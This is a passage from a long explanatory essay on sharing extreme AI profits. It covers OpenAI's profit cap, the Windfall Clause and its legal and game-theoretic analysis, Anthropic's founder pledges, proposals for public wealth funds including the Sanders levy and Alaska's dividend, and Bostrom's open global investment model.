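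According to Fortune (2025), critics also objected that profits meant for charity might now enrich investors, founders and employees. OpenAI can fairly reply that the Foundation's shares have grown along with everyone else's. But this doesn't answer people who supported the cap because they thought no small group should own most of an AGI company's profits. On the October 2025 figures, private shareholders would get 74 percent of those profits, however large, before any payout from the warrant.

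### Writing a cap that lasts

The company, its investors and the nonprofit had agreed to OpenAI's cap, and they were also the ones who could change it. Everyone else stood to lose the money above the cap but had no vote. Only the two attorneys general represented them, and they had to balance the cap against control and safety in the same negotiation.

A cap would be stronger if changing it required the consent of someone outside the company, such as a court or a separate charity with no shared directors. Its terms could also delay any change for ten years, so that the people who negotiated the change would be less likely to benefit. If the nonprofit sells its rights to returns above the cap, an independent valuer should publish the probabilities used to set the price, because the value of those rights depends almost entirely on how likely extreme success is.

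The company should also publish the total of all its caps every year. Otherwise, it could weaken a cap without anyone noticing. A cap of 100 times that rose by 20 percent a year would be more than 3,800 times after two decades, which is too high to limit returns much.

The contract's enforcement terms need similar care. They could name several outside groups that may sue, and start the time limit for suing only when the company publicly announces a change. Musk's case might then have been decided on what OpenAI did rather than on when he should have known about it.

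Capping returns is harder when shares trade on an exchange, but it is still possible. A nonprofit could hold the right to buy every share at, say, ten times today's price. All the shares would be identical, and nobody could make more than that price per share. But someone who bought at eight times today's price could gain at most 25 percent, so the company would struggle to raise money as it neared the limit. It could then issue a new class of shares with a higher limit, if the outside body agreed.

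Some warning signs appeared in OpenAI's case long before the cap went:

1. In 2019 OpenAI promised to stick to its mission but added that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".
2. It published the first round's multiple, while the later and larger rounds' multiples stayed private.
3. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. By the next year, the company was describing it as an obstacle to raising money.
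4. In 2024 investors obtained the right to withhold or reclaim money if OpenAI did not simplify its structure.

The last of these was probably the most serious. Once a company has spent money that it must repay if the cap stays, keeping the cap could bankrupt it, so its directors can no longer decide freely. A capped company's founding documents should therefore forbid it to accept money on such terms.

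## Promising in advance to share extreme profits

A profit cap limits what each investor can take out. A company could instead promise, on behalf of all its owners, to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. According to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, Nick Bostrom first proposed this. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a detailed plan.

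The promise covers windfall profits, which are so large that it makes sense to measure them as a share of world output. The company signs a contract with a body that will receive and spend the money. It signs before it has a serious prospect of owing anything.

### What a company would pay

O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative version works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The table shows how it would work with a world output of $120 trillion.

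| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Example of a year's profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% |
| Over 10% | 50% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

If the company makes a profit of $6 trillion, it pays nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $4.8 trillion. Divided equally among everyone alive, the payment would come to $117 each a year. In the bottom row, it would come to $984 each a year.

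Today's AI developers would probably owe nothing. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August was $65 billion, which would fall in the lowest bracket even if all of it were profit. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1 percent of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found none in history that had reached 1 percent. The 1 percent payment rate is roughly what large American companies already give to charity. It is meant mainly to get companies used to paying, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it hard to argue that it never took the promise seriously.

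The company keeps at least half of every extra dollar before tax, whereas OpenAI's investors would have kept nothing above their caps. The company therefore always has a reason to earn more. But in the bottom row, the company's owners would still have almost $16 trillion a year before tax, so the clause does little to satisfy someone who objects to any group holding that much.

### Why a company might sign

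The promise is cheap while a windfall is unlikely and far away. Suppose a company has a chance p of reaching windfall profits in T years, would then pay A every year, and discounts the future by 10 percent a year. Then

cost today = p × A × 0.9^T / 0.1.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Signing would cost this company about $649 million, around 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in cash that year.

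In return, the company might improve its relations with staff and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be slower to tax or seize a company that had promised their citizens a share. These benefits would start long before the payments.

The price has probably risen a lot since then. If the same windfall had a 10 percent chance of arriving in ten years, the promise would cost about $170 billion today, or 260 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this, and warned that a company that sees a windfall coming will be less willing to sign. The companies that are easiest to sign up are therefore the least likely to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues even argue that signing is evidence that a company does *not* expect a windfall.

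### Whether directors may agree to it

Directors of American companies have to act in the company's best interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away trillions. In Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, courts allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. They use the limit on tax deductions, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case on this point, the courts approved donations to a museum that were worth 7 percent of net income by one side's calculation and 15 to 17 percent by the other's.

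A third of all profits would look excessive by that standard. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The options were reasonable pay because such a large gain was very unlikely at the time.

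Shareholders would generally have three years from the signing to sue, and later payments wouldn't restart that period. Delaware courts are also reluctant to take away the contractual rights of an innocent third party, such as the charity that expects the money.

This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, because directors would then have to show benefits large enough to justify a promise worth many billions. A company that waits too long might lose both the legal freedom and the desire to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have more legal freedom to sign than most companies because they are public benefit corporations.

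### How sharing could make a race safer

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that a clause could also make companies more careful. They use an existing model of an AI race, which works like this:

- Each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the company with the highest c − s wins.
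- The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, or "enmity", measures how much companies mind losing. At 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ, and everyone knows it. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't raise its safety level above Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster.

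Now suppose that all the companies have promised to give away a share τ of the prize if they win. Losing is then less painful, because some of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Let d measure how bad it is for a company when the prize goes to these causes, on the same scale as e. The clause reduces enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The table continues the example with d at 0.3.

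| Share of the prize promised | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 34% | 27% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 34% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 86% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The leader does best by promising 86 percent, because a small part of a safe prize is worth more to it than a one-in-five chance of the whole. The 34 percent row corresponds to the $24 trillion profit in the earlier table. If this model is right, the illustrative brackets are far too low to make a race much safer.

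Bova and colleagues also work out when companies would join. In their standard case, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would promise the entire prize as long as d is no more than about 0.4. They become more willing as the race gets more dangerous, for example with more rivals. Once they know who is ahead, they can usually still find a clause that suits them all, unless the leader is so far ahead that it can already be fully safe. Such a leader would give up money and gain nothing.

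The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one winner, that disaster is equally bad for every company, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A single refusal, perhaps from a company in another country, would cancel everyone's promise.

The most doubtful assumption is that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues show that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement during the race, but a winner that has already avoided disaster would rather keep the money. If rivals think there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will honour a promise to share 86 percent, the promise has the same effect on them as a fully trusted promise to share 43 percent, and the chance of avoiding disaster is then 31 percent.

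### Profits that never appear

A company that owed a trillion dollars would look hard for ways to report less profit. O'Keefe and colleagues explain what would stop the obvious ones. If the company moves profits to a subsidiary, the contract can count the profits of the whole group. The company couldn't legally pay everything out to shareholders first, because it has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. If it sells its AI to a company that hasn't signed the contract, the sale price counts as profit.

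The last answer fails if the sale happens early enough. A company that sold its technology for $100 billion just before anyone realised what it could do would owe nothing under the illustrative brackets, and the buyer could then keep the whole windfall.

Reinvestment is a bigger loophole. A company that could have reported a profit of $6 trillion might spend $5.9 trillion on research and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues want to let companies reinvest sensibly, but leave the accounting rules for later. They suggest basing payments on the company's stock-market value instead of its profit, since shareholders would object if directors tried to push that value down. But the company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

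No accounting rule would help if the company took its gains as power rather than profit. It could use its AI to influence governments, or claim other galaxies without selling anything, while reporting very little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause shares money but leaves control of AI in private hands.

### Getting out of the contract

The AI researcher Jan Leike raised another problem in 2020. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion, perhaps under new leaders, that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. The people who draft the clause might have $10 million, a millionth as much. He compares this with a libel case in which McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars against two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1.

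Leike says he made up his numbers, and they are too high for the illustrative brackets. A company with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on fighting the obligation. Legal spending also has diminishing returns, because once a judge has heard the best lawyers in the world, another thousand would add little. But $2 trillion could also pay for lobbying to change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the other side's legal fees and share with that side any AI that would help the company in court.

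The company might come out ahead even if it lost in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the clause under English law, argues that breaking the contract early could be cheaper than keeping it. English judges value a lost chance as of the time of the breach, and ignore it if they consider it too speculative. Suppose a company privately sees a 50 percent chance that it will owe $1 trillion, while the judge sees a 1 percent chance. Keeping the promise would cost the company $500 billion on average, but breaking it would cost only $10 billion in damages.

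The contract could leave the valuation to a panel of experts, though the company would try to fill the panel with sceptics. A better solution is to promise a special class of shares instead of money. English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable, so they are more likely to order the company to hand over the shares.

New owners would inherit the contract. They couldn't cancel it alone, but they could persuade the recipient to amend it, much as OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to give up its claim to profits above the cap. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside party the right to sue the recipient's managers if they fail in their duties. As with a profit cap, any amendment should also need that party's consent.

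### Losing to companies that have not signed

Investors might prefer a company that hasn't promised to share extreme profits. A company that had made the promise would keep 84 cents of each dollar if it earned a profit of $6 trillion. An investor who cared only about that outcome should still choose it over a rival that hadn't made the promise if its chance of earning that profit was 12 percent and the rival's was 10 percent. The promise is a real handicap, but a company with a small technical lead could overcome it.

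O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay in shares and sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of those shares. This would make it easier to raise money, but each funding round would put more claims ahead of the public's.

### Nobody to receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients:

- A global fund, whose experts would pay for whatever does the most good per dollar.
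- A trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary.
- A fund that would use AI to pursue agreed goals such as ending hunger.

Experts would spend the money very differently from the trust. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has found that malaria prevention does more good per dollar than cash, so experts might send most of the money to a few poor countries. People elsewhere might then ask why they were getting nothing. The trust would avoid that complaint, but it would give a billionaire the same $117 as a farmer in Malawi.

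Waiting until the profits arrive to decide whether to share them is risky. In 1946 a Belgian mining company that had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

### Taxing later or sharing ownership sooner

Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues don't object, and suggest that a fair global tax could replace the clause. But they expect a national tax to help mainly the citizens of the company's host country, which is probably already rich.

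In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning think that both would come too late. By the time anyone needs a windfall payment, the people who control AI may be too powerful for anyone to make them pay. Huang and Manning favour "predistribution", giving people skills, access to AI and a share of its ownership before the gains become concentrated. Their model is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and loans for homes and businesses instead of just an income.

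They are right that an owner is in a stronger position than someone waiting for a payment, as long as courts still protect ownership. But early ownership costs companies or taxpayers much more up front, so it is harder to get agreement on it. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point about public wealth funds that would buy shares in AI companies. A clause that handed over some shares at signing would combine the two approaches.

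### What developers have promised so far

No developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The Windfall Trust set out to build the body that would receive the money. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a fund owned by all of humanity that would pay a basic income to the poorest people first. The Trust now works mostly with governments. It has published a policy atlas, and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* announces further tools to help governments plan for economic disruption. Its founding researcher still argues for a worldwide dividend (Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*). The change of focus makes sense while there is no windfall to manage, but it leaves no organisation obviously ready to receive one.

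All seven of Anthropic's founders have instead personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

The Anthropic founders' giving pledges have no legal force. Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the document it filed before selling shares to the public in November, as quoted in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. The founders have not yet decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

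Each founder has about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offer price of $83 a share, 80 percent of the founders' combined holdings is worth about $112 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion soon after the sale. The company matches employees' gifts at up to three to one (Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

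The fund and the founders' pledged shares together make up about 12 percent of Anthropic. If charities held all these shares and Anthropic paid out all its profits, then at annual profits below about $2.9 trillion the charities would receive more than the illustrative Windfall Clause would bring in. Above that level, the clause would bring in more. Gifts of shares therefore suit a very successful company, unless it takes over a large part of the world economy, which is the case the clause is designed for.

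### How a binding promise differs from a pledge

A Windfall Clause is legally binding, so if a company that had signed one refused to pay, the recipient could take it to court, even if the company had changed owners. If one of Anthropic's founders decides to keep the money they promised to give away, other people can object but can't force them to pay.

American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the donor gets nothing in return. Some states, including New York and California, also require that the charity or someone else acted on the promise. By calling their pledges revocable, the founders have probably made them unenforceable, since no charity could reasonably count on the money.

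This is normal for very rich donors. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away at least half of their wealth, isn't binding either, and only 36 percent of the original signers who have died had kept it. But some personal promises are binding, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs commit to donating part of what they make when they sell their shares.

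Anthropic's founders could make their 80 percent promise binding by signing a contract with a named charity, or by giving the shares away now. If they are free to sell their shares and still haven't done either, outsiders shouldn't count on the promise being kept.

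## Giving the public a stake, in one country or worldwide

The appeal of giving the public a stake in AI companies before profits become extreme is that people who already own shares don't have to rely on promises, such as the pledges of Anthropic's founders, who can still change their minds. Companies could donate the shares, governments could take them by law, or people could buy them on an open market. Existing shareholders would bear the cost in the first two cases, and buyers would in the third.

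### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Such a fund belongs to the public, holds shares in companies, and either spends the returns on citizens or pays the returns to them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's version would buy a broad mix of assets, including AI companies, and send the returns directly to citizens. The paper did not specify where the money for the fund would come from.

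OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Salvaggio's *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI published them while it was facing tougher competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

By July, the proposal was for every leading American developer to give 5 percent of its shares to a common fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Altman had reportedly taken the idea directly to President Trump. Trump sounded interested in Axios' *Trump* (2026), where he describes arrangements in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner" of the companies.

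The talks were still "very preliminary" that month, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that any deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to PYMNTS, the administration had also talked to several other AI companies about voluntarily giving up shares, but it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported the plan, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reported.

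One suggestion was to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) explains that these accounts may hold only funds that track the overall American stock market, so Congress would have to change the law before a child's account could hold donated OpenAI shares.

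A 5 percent stake also wouldn't give the public much say over AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit would still appoint all the directors, however many ordinary shares the government held.

### The Sanders levy

Senator Bernie Sanders would take ten times as much and would not ask the companies first. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, whose official summary sets out these terms:

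- Each large AI company pays a one-time tax of 50 percent of its equity, in shares, within 90 days.
- The tax covers companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI computing, AI data centres or advanced robotics. Smaller companies owe nothing until they reach that level.
- A company with other kinds of business has to split them off, so that the public gets half of the AI business only.
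- The fund pays out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in cash to Americans and partly for purposes such as health care, education and housing.
- Seven commissioners run the fund and vote its shares. The president nominates them from a list that Congress draws up, and the Senate confirms them.
- Companies that move abroad still owe the tax if they keep their American management or most of their shareholders.

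Sanders's main argument is that AI companies built their models from what everybody else had written and made. He also wants the votes that come with the shares. Half of the shares would let the commissioners block any decision that needs a majority, though they would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

A levy of this kind needs careful wording. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If its owners hand over 50 of them, the fund owns half the company. If the company issues 50 new shares instead, the fund owns 50 out of 150, or a third. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to give the fund half.

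The $200 million threshold is a more serious problem because the full amount falls due as soon as a company reaches it. A company worth $5 billion with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but another $1 million in sales would cost its owners $2.5 billion. They would have a strong incentive to limit the company's growth or split it in two. A rate that rose gradually with size would avoid this.

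Critics quoted by The Center Square said the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The rule about moving offshore partly addresses this, because an existing company couldn't avoid the bill by changing its address. But the rule wouldn't cover a new company started in Canada or Singapore with foreign managers and investors, and those investors could keep twice as much of whatever they built.

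A levy could be smaller than this. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes an earlier proposal by two law professors for a tax that companies would pay in shares, without giving the government a controlling stake. A compulsory 5 percent levy would raise as much as the plan OpenAI discussed, but companies couldn't opt out.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The next Congress may be friendlier to it, since politicians who campaigned against data centres are about to take control (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). The president could still veto the bill.

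### What a share of the fund would be worth

Headlines about public stakes usually give the value of the shares, which people can easily mistake for income. At OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion in the spring, 5 percent of the company was worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of 340 million Americans. They could have that $125 only once, by selling the whole stake. If a permanent fund instead paid out 5 percent of its value annually, each American would get $6.25 a year.

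The table gives both figures for several stakes, and shows what would happen if the fund shared the money among 8.3 billion people.

| Stake | Total value | Value per American, once | Payment per American, yearly | Value per person worldwide, once | Payment per person worldwide, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6.25 | $5.12 | $0.26 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 | $7.53 | $0.38 |
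| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.75 trillion together | $137.5 billion | $404 | $20 | $17 | $0.83 |
| 50% of large AI companies (Sanders's estimate) | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,029 | $843 | $42 |

The last row uses an estimate from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office. If a 50 percent levy produces a $7 trillion fund, the companies must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, are together worth about $4.5 trillion even at their later, higher valuations, so most of the total presumably comes from chip makers and cloud computing businesses. The estimate also assumes that the levy wouldn't lower share prices.

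On those assumptions, most Americans would gain. The levy would take half of everyone's shares in the affected companies, including those in their pensions, and give each person a claim worth $20,600, so anyone with less than about $41,200 in those companies would gain.

None of these payments would replace a wage. A fund paying out 5 percent a year would need about $82 trillion to give every American $1,000 a month. Sanders's fund would have to grow twelvefold to reach that, and a 5 percent stake in the same companies would have to grow about 117-fold. A small stake can support people only if AI companies come to dominate the economy, which is also when people would most need the money.

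Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would shrink the public's stake in the companies. Fast-growing companies seldom pay large dividends, so the fund would have to raise the cash by selling about 5 percent of its shares each year. After 20 years it would have 36 percent of them left, and a stake of 50 percent would have shrunk to 18 percent. Sanders's commissioners would lose their power to block decisions as soon as the fund sold any shares, because it would start with exactly half. Levies on newly large companies would top up the fund but wouldn't restore its stake in the old ones.

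The public could eventually get more by taking less at first. If a fund kept all its shares for 20 years while the companies grew at 20 percent a year, it could then pay out 38 times as much as it could have at the start. But people who lose their jobs next year would need money long before then.

### Whether an ordinary tax would do the same

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance quoted by Axios, argued for taxing AI companies instead of taking shares in them: "JUST. TAX. THEM." In some ways the American government already owns part of every profitable company, because federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of taxable profits. A 5 percent shareholder has a claim on 5 percent of the remaining 79 cents in each dollar, or about 4 cents. Congress could therefore raise roughly as much as a 5 percent stake would by taxing AI companies at 25 percent, without taking any shares.

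A tax on profits and public ownership of shares are less alike while companies are losing money. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI projected in internal documents total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029. A tax on profits would raise very little from OpenAI in those years, but its shares are valuable now because investors expect large profits later. Shareholders also benefit from gains that a company reinvests and never reports as profit.

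Matching the Sanders levy would take a tax rate of about 60 percent. At that rate, the choice between tax and shares matters much more, because a permanent tax takes a cut of every future project, while a one-time levy on existing shares can't discourage work that companies have already done. The levy has this advantage only if investors believe it won't be repeated. If they expected another in ten years, it would discourage them much as a tax would.

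### What happened in Alaska

Alaska has the best-known fund of this kind. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend. The fund has more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend made people stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched its earlier trends. The dividend had no clear effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found that in Anchorage, incidents involving alcohol or drugs rose by about 10 percent and property crime fell by about 8 percent in the four weeks after each payment.

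These results should ease the worry that a small dividend would ruin people's habits, but we can't learn much from them about what people would do with $50,000 a year, or in an economy that had no use for their work.

Alaska's politics may be more instructive than its economics. Paying $1,000 to about 740,000 people costs $740 million, or 0.8 percent of the fund. A 5 percent payout would have given everyone about $6,000, but the state now spends most of what it withdraws on public services. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could decide how much to pay, regardless of the formula in the statute.

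A public fund can survive for decades while its payments to the public shrink. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the state fund's savings but not its dividend. Anyone designing an AI fund who cares about the payments should protect both, and should treat it as a warning if politicians start describing the dividend as one budget item among many.

Alaska also sells its oil and invests the money in other assets, so a fall in the oil price doesn't ruin its fund. A fund made up of donated AI shares would instead depend on the price of those shares. Suppose it has $42.5 billion and can either keep everything in one AI company, or keep a tenth there and put the rest into assets that will double in value.

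| What happens to the AI company | Value per American, all in the company | Value per American, a tenth in the company |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | $0 | $225 |
| It grows a hundredfold | $12,500 | $1,475 |

Ordinary financial advice favours the right-hand column. But someone who wants the public to share in AGI's extreme profits has to accept much of the risk in the other column, because a fund that sells its AI shares early gives up its claim on those profits. Holding shares in several competing AI companies would at least remove the need to guess which will win.

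### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company earns less when it holds back a dangerous model. Suppose blocking a release cut OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by a tenth. The public would lose $6.25 billion, or $18 per American, if it owned 5 percent of the shares, and $62.5 billion, or $184 per American, if it owned 50 percent.

The conflict is real but not entirely new, since the government already loses tax revenue whenever it restricts a profitable company. A 5 percent stake would add little temptation, because the money involved is small next to a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The temptation could be strong with a 50 percent stake and a yearly payment that voters can see. If the value of all the affected companies fell by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly share would drop by about $100. Voters might then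 oppose safety rules for the same reason shareholders do.

Sanders expects ownership to make regulation easier, because the commissioners could stop a decision from inside the company without waiting for a new law. They would have to promote public safety, and one of the seven would be an AI safety expert. But they would also have to look after the fund's finances, and the bill leaves them to balance the two.

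The bill would also concentrate power in a single commission, which would hold half of the votes at every large AI company in the United States. Four commissioners could therefore block decisions at all of these companies at once, a power no private investor has ever had. People who support the levy because they don't want one group to control AGI should ask who would check the commission, especially if a president found ways to fill it with loyal members. The fund could instead hold nonvoting shares, or several independent bodies could each vote part of its holding. Either change would weaken Sanders's safety argument somewhat without reducing the income.

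### Favours, rescues and losses

OpenAI made its offer when it needed something from the government. According to NBC Palm Springs, the White House had recently asked it to limit the launch of a new model to government-approved partners. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to gain favour than a way to benefit the public.

Donated shares are worth something to the people who receive them, even if the investor is right that the motive is selfish. Whether the donor gets special treatment matters more. A law that set the same percentage for every developer would prevent companies from using shares to win favors, while a private deal between one company and one president would leave plenty of room for it. The clearest sign of trouble would be a company that donated shares and got permission to release a model in the same month.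 The Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported by Fortune, so this kind of deal is no longer unusual.

Owning shares could also make the government more willing to rescue a failing company. Sanders's bill sensibly bars the fund itself from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. It would be under more pressure to do so if 340 million people were about to lose a dividend.

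The objection that taxpayers would bear the companies' losses is weaker when the shares are free. Shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts, so the public can lose only what it received. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies bear the losses and the government doesn't. The government would have no purchase price to lose, but people who had come to rely on the yearly payment would lose income if it fell. A company that keeps losing money will also keep selling new shares to cover its costs, which would shrink the public's stake. If it increased the number of shares by a tenth, the public's 5 percent would become about 4.5 percent.

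A government that buys a stake, however, puts public money at risk. The United States paid $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. By July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, partly because all chip stocks were rising, for a gain of about $35 billion, or roughly $100 per American. The shares could easily have fallen instead. Before Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, the research firm New Constructs said it might be worth as little as $144 billion. If that proves right, a government that paid $15 billion for 1 percent of the company will have lost more than $13 billion.

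### Letting the whole world buy in

Nick Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies should develop AGI, that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in them, and that the host government should regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The world already partly resembles this model, and Bostrom thinks one of the model's main uses is as a reason not to move further away from it, for example by nationalising AI.

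Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Property law is old and tested, while an institution invented for AGI would not be. Powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to defend everyone's ownership. And the model could start immediately, without a treaty. The second reason also applies between countries, because a government that owns part of a rival's AI company has less to fear if that company wins. He doesn't think this would make China abandon its own projects today, but it might make the race slightly less urgent.

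Bostrom separates profits from votes through different classes of shares. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10, and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. A limit of perhaps 20 percent would stop any one country from buying too much.

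The number of shares in each class matters enormously. This example assumes a billion shares in all, and the same profit on each.

| Class | Number of shares | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 million | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 million | 1% | 84.7% |

Here the public gets 90 percent of the money and almost no control, while the holders of 1 percent of the shares can outvote everybody else five to one. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but his model allows this. A 20 percent limit per country wouldn't prevent it either, unless the limit applied to votes as well as shares. Anyone judging such a company should first ask for these percentages.

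The promise not to seize the companies is the part of Bostrom's proposal most likely to cause trouble later. He wants governments to rule out nationalisation and "confiscatory taxes", if possible in law and treaties. He also suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that could together shut down the company's computers if the United States broke the promise. These measures would protect foreign investors such as a Chilean pension fund, but they would also make the Sanders levy impossible, and possibly the heavy capital tax that Trammell and Patel think full automation would call for.

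Investors need some assurance, or foreigners won't buy shares. But a permanent guarantee would lock in whatever distribution of shares existed when AGI arrived. Bostrom designed his model for the period before full superintelligence and expects governance to change after that, so letting the guarantees expire would fit his reasoning. The guarantees could also set a maximum tax rate, so investors would know how much they could lose without being promised everything.

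### People who can't afford shares

Selling shares in AGI to the public would give most people only a small stake, because they can't afford many shares. The price already includes the profits that other investors expect, so families that do buy shares earn more than a normal return only if AI does better than those investors expect. Buying shares is more like buying insurance than receiving a gift, because the shares pay out if AI companies take over people's jobs.

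Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what the realistic alternative is. He uses the Gini coefficient, on which a higher figure means more inequality, to compare his model with an American government project. If every American owned an equal part of the project and nobody else owned any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. Worldwide ownership of shares is slightly less unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

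His comparison is fair, but both figures are terrible, and neither arrangement gives much to a farmer in Bangladesh. Giving away even a small part of the shares would do more. If 5 percent were divided equally among everyone in the world, and the rest stayed as unequally owned as shares are now, the figure would fall from 0.91 to 0.86. With 50 percent, it would fall to about 0.46. It therefore makes more sense to combine open purchase with a public stake than to choose between them.

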